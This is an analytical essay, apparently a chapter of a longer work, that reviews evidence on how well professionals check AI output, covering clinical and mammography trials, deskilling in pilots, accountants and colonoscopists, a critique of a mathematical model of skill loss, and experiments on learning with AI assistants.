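In the best-known medical trial of this kind, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

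The physicians did not review the answers that scored 92%, so the gap between 76% and 92% does not show how much good advice they rejected, though people often read it that way. The researchers produced those answers with a prompt they had refined in advance. The physicians asked GPT-4 whatever they liked, and more than half of them had used it less than once a month or never. The gap may therefore include a good deal of advice that they never asked for. The researchers thought that training in writing prompts might help, but the trial did not test that.

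Some of the same researchers then ran a trial on deciding what to do for a patient, which is closer to treatment planning. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about cases with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The graders did not deduct points for bad answers, so the trial could show what GPT-4 added to a plan but little about any harm it did. Longer answers may also have scored better because they contained more.

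Newer trials have mostly found that AI helps physicians, without showing that physicians improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that either was better than the AI alone.

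Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the model per case and often left out its valuable suggestions. Had they included those suggestions, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the model's, because the physicians were contributing something that the model lacked.

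In a smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations. They mainly added tests, treatments and referrals they had forgotten, and they made very few harmful changes. These physicians used the AI's recommendations to look for gaps in their own plans, rather than approving a finished plan.

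One recent experiment provides enough detail to calculate h and f. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

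The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so h was 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so f was 10%. Per 100 questions, their review removed 4.2 errors and added 9.1. To break even, they would have had to correct 67 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, more than twice as many as they did. CORA was running on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, and a stronger model would have left them fewer errors to correct.

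Goh, Wu and Chanda and their colleagues all used written cases or questions, so the physicians could not examine the patient or ask her anything. This removes one of the main reasons for having a physician check the plan, and it limits how far such figures support letting the machine answer by itself. Someone who can see that a patient's arms are thin has information the dosing tool lacks and may correct far more than 34% of the resulting errors, but none of these trials measured this.

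### Breast screening and the cost of checking

The strongest evidence that clinicians with AI do better than clinicians alone comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram, then sent those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting suspicious findings.

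Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Because single readings might miss some cancers, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence against a substantial increase with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have harmed anyone.

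MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that made this comparison. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists. The radiologist working with the AI may have improved slightly on the AI alone.

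Sánchez's hypothesis about the effort of verification may explain why AI helped radiologists in MASAI but did not help physicians in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. A radiologist can judge a marked spot in seconds, but checking a treatment plan takes most of the reasoning needed to make one. Omissions are especially laborious to check for, and Wu and colleagues found that they made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' recommendations.

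Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and the contrast behind it is weaker than it looks. Physicians with AI also did better than physicians alone in the management trial and the study by Wu and colleagues, although both involved whole plans. MASAI also differed from the GPT-4 diagnosis trial in that its software did one narrow job and directed a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to need one, much as the clinic in the earlier example could direct its physician to five patients out of 100.

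Some whole plans are also easy to check. An engineer could have found Sleipner's error with one line of arithmetic, without repeating the computer analysis. The effort needed to check a plan depends on whether such a shortcut exists and whether the professional knows it. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would give physicians the same wrong plans with and without a quick way to check them.

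### Why explanations often fail to improve the check

In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled in 2024, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together, even though an explanation ought to reduce the work of checking a plan. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the harm.

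An explanation helps someone detect errors only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Often it doesn't, because the same system produces both the answer and the explanation. CORA's citations were some guide to whether its answers were right. It was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the citations could also make wrong answers look supported. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a different one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did.

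Trusting CORA was usually the better choice when a source seemed to support its answer. In 144 such cases, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, and CORA was right in 121. But this trust left physicians with little protection when the support was misleading. Citations can also make people more willing to accept good advice. Physicians who had started with the wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time when none did.

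An explanation also describes only what the software considered, so it may not reveal an error caused by information the software lacked. For the woman with the blood clot, a dosing tool could accurately list her age, sex and creatinine level as its inputs, and every step would be correct, but her physician would not learn about her missing muscle from the explanation.

Even so, the form of the explanation can matter a great deal. Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis alone and a list of five possible diagnoses both produced much smaller gains, neither statistically significant. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI's output included an explanation, though other differences between the experiments may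 explain that result.

People may need to learn which explanations to believe. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the 74 studies from the 2024 paper, only 10 of which had any condition that told participants the correct answer after each case. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and no study had deliberately varied the feedback.

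Feedback is also harder to get in a hospital than in an experiment. A physician may learn weeks later that a patient bled, or never hear of it, and she cannot see what would have happened under the plan she rejected.

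## How experienced professionals lose skills they stop practising

A professional can catch a wrong plan only if she still knows what a right one looks like. In the override formula, this ability is part of h, the chance that she corrects an error. Bainbridge's argument implies that h falls when a machine does the task for years. Researchers have since studied pilots, accountants and endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera), and found that some skills declined much less than others.

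### Which skills fade first

In the 1970s, researchers studied what pilots could still do after a break from flying. Pilots who had learned instrument flying well kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their cognitive skills deteriorated markedly within a few months. They had trouble carrying out procedures from memory, doing flight calculations, and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

Pilots probably retain their steering skills longer than their memory of procedures because they can see and correct steering errors as they fly. When the nose drifts, the pilot notices and corrects it, and each correction is a little practice. If she has forgotten a step in a procedure, nothing in the cockpit reminds her of it. If so, a physician who has let software choose her patients' anticoagulant doses for a year would still examine a patient fluently, but she might lose the habit of asking whether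 a normal creatinine level reliably indicates healthy kidneys in someone with so little muscle.

Those pilots had stopped flying. Professionals who use AI usually keep working and hand over only part of the job, so studies of earlier tools offer a closer comparison. Their results are mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They also cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Pupils using a calculator still decide what to calculate, whereas a program that writes a whole treatment plan takes over that kind of decision too. This is the main reason to expect a different result, but Margondai and colleagues regard it as a hypothesis with little support so far.

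### Pilots who could still fly but lost track of where they were

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known test of professionals who work with automation every day. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied the level of automation. The levels ranged from automation flying the aircraft to pilots flying by hand from basic instrument readings, with the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. The researchers counted errors in speed, altitude and course that were large enough to matter in a real flight.

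*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation account of a study of pilots, reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Margondai and colleagues add that pilots also became worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and that automation made their minds wander more.

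Sixteen pilots is a small group, and nobody had tested them before their years of automated flying, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The finding on hand-flying is also disputed. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that cockpit automation does erode pilots' fine motor skills. The two results could both be true if hand-flying declines enough for instruments to detect but rarely enough to endanger a flight, though neither study was designed to settle that.

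The kinds of skill that held up worst in the simulator are those a professional needs to catch silent failures in machine-generated plans. She has to know what state the patient or structure is in and notice when a reading does not fit. She could also misjudge her own decline, because the parts of the job she still does by hand would feel as easy as ever.

### Accountants without their software

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. The system was conventional software without AI. When it was withdrawn, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

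The accountants' work is closer to a physician's than the simulator task is, because it is office work with rules, exceptions and time to think. Their loss was also more complete, since they no longer knew how to do some of their tasks, whereas the pilots could still attempt theirs but made more errors. But this is one group using one system, and an office also changes in other ways over ten years. Any accountant who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the manual method, which would be never-skilling rather than skill loss.

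The accountants' experience suggests that the length of disuse matters a great deal, but it doesn't show when they lost their skills, which could have been in the second year or the ninth. Finding out would require testing people without the tool repeatedly over the period in which they use it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is unusually well suited to such measurement. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the bowel and, while withdrawing it, searches the lining for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Clinics routinely record this rate, and doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. The computer-aided detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

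Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used data from four Polish centres that introduced such software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software turned on automatically for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without help after they began using AI. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies the same doctors had done before the software arrived. They used roughly three months of data for each group, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived.

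The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is uncertain.

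After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of finding none. A detection rate of 28.4% is odds of about 0.40, and multiplying that by 0.69 gives about 0.27, or a detection rate of 21.5%. The adjusted fall is therefore slightly larger than the unadjusted one.

Detection fell unevenly, by 12.1 points at one centre and 8.4 at another, both of which had started with high rates. The published counts imply drops of only about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Five of the 19 endoscopists were women, and their combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients after the software arrived, roughly two-thirds of them patients of the five women. There is no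 obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter here, but the split shows that the result depends heavily on a few people.

When the software was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This was higher than their 22.4% on days without it, but lower than their 28.4% before they had any software.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients before and after were different. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. If the patients from the waiting lists were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. This would also explain the low detection rate of 25.3% with the software on.

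Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group had more men and more sedated patients, both of which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and age had the largest effect in the analysis. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, so they treated a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old alike. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, concludes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that differences between the patients probably still distort the result.

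Zhou also points out that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel as the camera comes out. Doctors who hurry this inspection find less. The endoscopists may have hurried because they had nearly twice as many procedures to do, which would be a workload problem. They may also have hurried because they had got used to the AI's help, which would be an effect of the AI. Without withdrawal times, nobody can tell whether either happened.

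Margondai and colleagues also report the objection that other measures of quality did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I think this is the weakest of the criticisms.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant because the counts vary so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. That is reassuring, but doctors found only about 90 in total, too few for the study to have detected a 20% drop.

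The objection I would press hardest concerns speed.

Three months is probably too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma through lack of practice, especially as these doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who are used to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Zhou describes an experiment that fits this, in which viewers of colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the software was marking polyps. Doctors who have learned to wait for the software to mark polyps may continue to search less widely when it is off.

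van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading. They call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors spend less effort on spotting and more on other things, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. This is harmless as long as the clinic keeps enough unaided skill for the days when the tool is missing or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but the Polish figures give it little support, since better exposure of the bowel should have pushed the rate with AI above the old unaided rate.

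In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly describe their study as generating a hypothesis, and they ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez, reviewing the field in October 2026, also treats the study as an early signal and adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

### Whether the software helps in the first place

Skill loss would matter less if the software more than made up for it. A colonoscopy produces around 50,000 video frames, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them, so a program that checks every frame ought to help. In one early randomised trial, published in 2020, the detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without.

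Results from ordinary practice are less impressive. When Zhou's own hospital tried the software for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a randomised trial in which very experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports another trial, in which the software did not significantly raise the detection rate at centres that already did well. Doctors using it found more adenomas per patient, but the extra ones were mostly tiny. However, the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a large trial in which the software did help in routine practice. It also notes that no randomised trial has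 yet shown that the software prevents bowel cancer or deaths from it.

The Polish study suggests that these trials may overstate the benefit of AI. Most of them compared colonoscopies done with AI to colonoscopies done without it. If the same doctors did both, and using the software had made them worse without it, their results without AI would understate how well they did before they started using it. A trial run in Poland in early 2022 would have found detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, a gain of 2.9 points. A comparison with the previous autumn would have found a loss of 3.1 points. Zhou objects that this explanation is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison groups had used AI before.

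The stakes are easy to calculate. Let g be the gain in detection when the software is on, l the loss when it is off, and a the share of procedures in which it is on, all compared with a clinic that never had it. The clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall if

a·g > (1 − a)·l

Suppose the doctors' loss, l, is 6 points, as in Poland. If the 8-point difference in the meta-analysis is all genuine gain, the clinic benefits overall if the software is on for more than 43% of procedures. If 6 of those 8 points are the doctors' loss in the comparison group, the genuine gain is only 2 points, and the software must be on for more than 75% of procedures. A clinic that uses it nearly all the time benefits in both cases, but it is also harmed most when the software fails.

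### Norway and Japan

By late 2026, no published study had reproduced the Polish fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In Norway, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were not. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than at least one adenoma, because confirming an adenoma requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

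| Study and group | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance barely changed between the first and last phases. Three of the six improved and three got worse, as would be expected by chance. The inexperienced doctors found more with the software on, but after adjustment their results in the last phase were no different from those in the first.

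This study is better evidence than the Polish one in some respects, because it was planned in advance, had more procedures per doctor, and ran at three different kinds of clinic. But it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

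The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have missed mostly small growths, and the Norwegian study did not count growths under 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the software while using it, so they had less reason to rely on it.

Pedersen and colleagues give most weight to timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors were searching less hard but had not forgotten anything. It would reassure a clinic that gives up its software permanently, but less so one whose software fails unexpectedly, because its doctors would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

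A Japanese study also seems reassuring at first. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it in matched patients. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

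Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The Japanese doctors might have improved faster without the software, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used it.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), by two Oxford researchers, points out that in the same data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm from using the software rather than a loss of skill. However, a doctor is much less likely to overlook an invasive cancer than a tiny polyp, so it is also possible that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

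The colonoscopy studies suggest that effort may drop in the short term, but they do not prove a lasting loss of skill. They cover months or a few years of partial use. None of them tested a situation like the accountants', in which the software did the task every time for more than a decade.

### A model of skill and delegation

Since nobody has followed professionals for that long, some researchers have turned to mathematics. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a model of how skill changes when people hand work to a machine. Its central equation is

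dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery), and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of the work she delegates, from 0 to 1. The learning rate α sets how quickly practice builds skill, and the forgetting rate β sets how quickly skill fades without practice. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning again.

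The first half of the equation describes learning. Learning is proportional to 1 − D because people learn only from the work they do themselves, to H + ε because they build on what they already know, and to 1 − H because they have less left to learn as they near mastery. The second half describes forgetting, which is faster the more they delegate and the more skill they have.

If D stays fixed, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Ignoring ε, that means

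αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by αH(1 − D) and rearranging gives the resting level of skill,

H* = 1 − (β/α)·D/(1 − D)

Suppose β/α is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. Someone who delegates half her work has D/(1 − D) = 1 and settles at a skill of 0.8. Someone who delegates four-fifths has D/(1 − D) = 4 and settles at 0.2. Above five-sixths, the formula gives a negative number, which means her skill eventually disappears. Delegating the first half of her work lowers her skill by 0.2, and delegating the next three-tenths lowers it by another 0.6. If the model is right, the last few cases a professional still does herself preserve far more of her skill than the first few she delegates would have.

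The conclusion depends heavily on β/α. At 0.05, a person who delegates four-fifths of her work would keep a skill of 0.8.

### The claimed threshold and the claim of irreversible loss

In the full model, people also choose how much to delegate. A second equation describes that choice:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. When the AI is better than the person, she delegates more, at a speed set by γ. She also delegates more if her colleagues do, where D̄ is their average delegation and δ is the strength of the social pressure. Delegation lowers her skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so she delegates still more.

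Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some randomness. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. They conclude that skill collapses once K passes a threshold near 0.85, and that GPT-4 reached this threshold in March 2023. They also claim that the loss is nearly irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

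The paper acknowledges that the threshold follows from the form of the equations and that nobody has observed it. The evidence for the numbers in the equations is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated β for students, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and pilots, using one measurement of decline for each group. For endoscopists, they calculated that a constant weekly rate of 0.02 would produce the Polish fall of 21% over 12 weeks. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, and so can a straight line, so the fit does not test the model. The estimate also assumes that the Polish fall was a loss of skill.

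The figure for pilots is even weaker. In the study it comes from, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% decline in the average pilot's skill over 20 years. They say the decline is slow because motor skills last, but the tasks the pilots failed tested awareness.

None of these four estimates measures β/α, the ratio that determines the level at which skill settles. To estimate β, Park and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the ratio 0.02 for endoscopists. In their simulations, they set α to 0.05 and β to 0.03, a ratio of 0.6. Someone who delegates half her work would keep 98% of her skill at the first ratio and 40% at the second.

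Park and colleagues did fit both rates to one larger set of data, the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The model matched the 102 scores closely. But countries with high scores in one year tend to have high scores in the next, which makes a close match easier, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. Park and colleagues accept that the match does not establish a cause. Even if it did, a result about 15-year-olds would be weak evidence about surgeons or engineers who have already learned their profession.

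The scale for K is also doubtful. Park and colleagues divide an AI's score on each of four tests by an expert's score and average the ratios. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-4 gets 0.86, just over the threshold, but a less generous reading of its bar exam result lowers this to 0.83, just under. None of the tests involves choosing a dose for a patient with wasted muscles or finding a polyp. A high score also does not show that professionals delegate their work, which is what erodes skill in the model.

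The threshold may depend partly on the skill the simulated people start with. They begin at about 0.80 and delegate more when K is higher than their skill, and the collapse begins when K rises a little above 0.80.

The model's own equation does not support the claim that skill loss is nearly irreversible. Park and colleagues say that someone who starts from zero skill and stops delegating needs about 2,000 time steps to get back to 0.5. Learning at the initial, very slow rate throughout would take only 1,000 steps, and in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with the same values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps. In the simulations, complete delegation halves a full skill in about 23 steps, so recovery takes about four times as long as loss, not orders of magnitude longer.

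The model contains a different trap, in which a person with little skill keeps delegating as long as the AI is available and better than she is, and so never gets the practice that would restore her skill. She could relearn the task in a reasonable time, but on any given day she has no reason to start.

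## How training with AI can stop skills from forming

The Polish endoscopists had a detection rate from before they used the software, so a decline could be noticed. A trainee who has used such software since her first colonoscopy has no such rate to compare against. If she never learns to search the bowel properly, her record will not show a decline, and her results may look good as long as the software is on.

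The same tool can therefore help an expert and harm a learner. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard explains that AI helps her because she is confident she has mastered what doctors do but is less sure of keeping up with the facts. Her students and residents are still working toward that mastery.

Learners are also poor judges of their own ability. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and between 95% and 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. The study did not involve chatbots, but a student who overrates herself has little reason to practise a task that a machine already does well.

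Younger physicians use these tools most. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that in the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. For residents and fellows, who are still in training, the ratio was 1.8.

### Why an attempt teaches more than an answer

Suppose a supervisor asks a resident to choose the anticoagulant dose for the woman with the blood clot. The resident sees a normal creatinine level and picks the standard dose. The supervisor tells her to look at the patient's arms, and she works out why that level is misleading. She now knows about the problem and knows that she is liable to miss it. If a tool had given her the reduced dose with a correct explanation, she might have found it obvious and never realised that she would have got the dose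 wrong.

*Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes the same process in law firms. A junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior one marks it up, and the junior revises it. Cline draws on the theory of deliberate practice, which holds that people become experts by working on tasks beyond their current ability, with immediate feedback and chances to correct their mistakes.

If an AI tool supplies the answer first, learners don't attempt the problem themselves. But it can also give feedback on their attempts at any hour, and on more attempts than most supervisors would have patience for. Whether learners develop the skill depends largely on which way they use the tool.

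### Software engineers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 software engineers, run for the AI company Anthropic. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an AI assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

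The engineers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is clear either way. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer most needs to catch a wrong machine-generated plan. A likely reason is that the engineers with AI ran into fewer errors during the task, a median of one compared with three for those without AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it works. Engineers who put in the effort of typing out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

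Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the engineers with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
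| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. This suggests the assistant did no harm to people who used it to understand the task. But the engineers chose how to use it, and someone who is already struggling is more likely to ask for one fix after another and would probably have done badly on the quiz anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, makes this objection to several of them.

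The participants also had little reason to learn, since the researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't show what they would remember a month later. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were experienced programmers learning Trio. On the other hand, the assistant answered only when asked. Newer coding agents can do the whole job from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to leave people with even less understanding.

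### School students with and without hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these classroom experiments, conducted with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

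Some classes practised using only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of the full answer. The table shows the no-AI group's average scores out of 100 and the scores the researchers' estimates imply for the other two groups.

| Group | Practice, with any AI | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
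| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, which is 17% of the no-AI average. The small drop with GPT Tutor could easily be due to chance.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base solved the mathematics problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Its errors of reasoning badly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, so there is little sign that it taught students wrong methods. Students who copy an answer without following it learn neither the method nor its mistakes, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch". A current model would get nearly all these problems right, which would raise practice scores and give students even less reason to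 think.

Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

The experiment cannot show that hints prevented the harm to learning, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) adds that avoiding harm is different from helping. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook.

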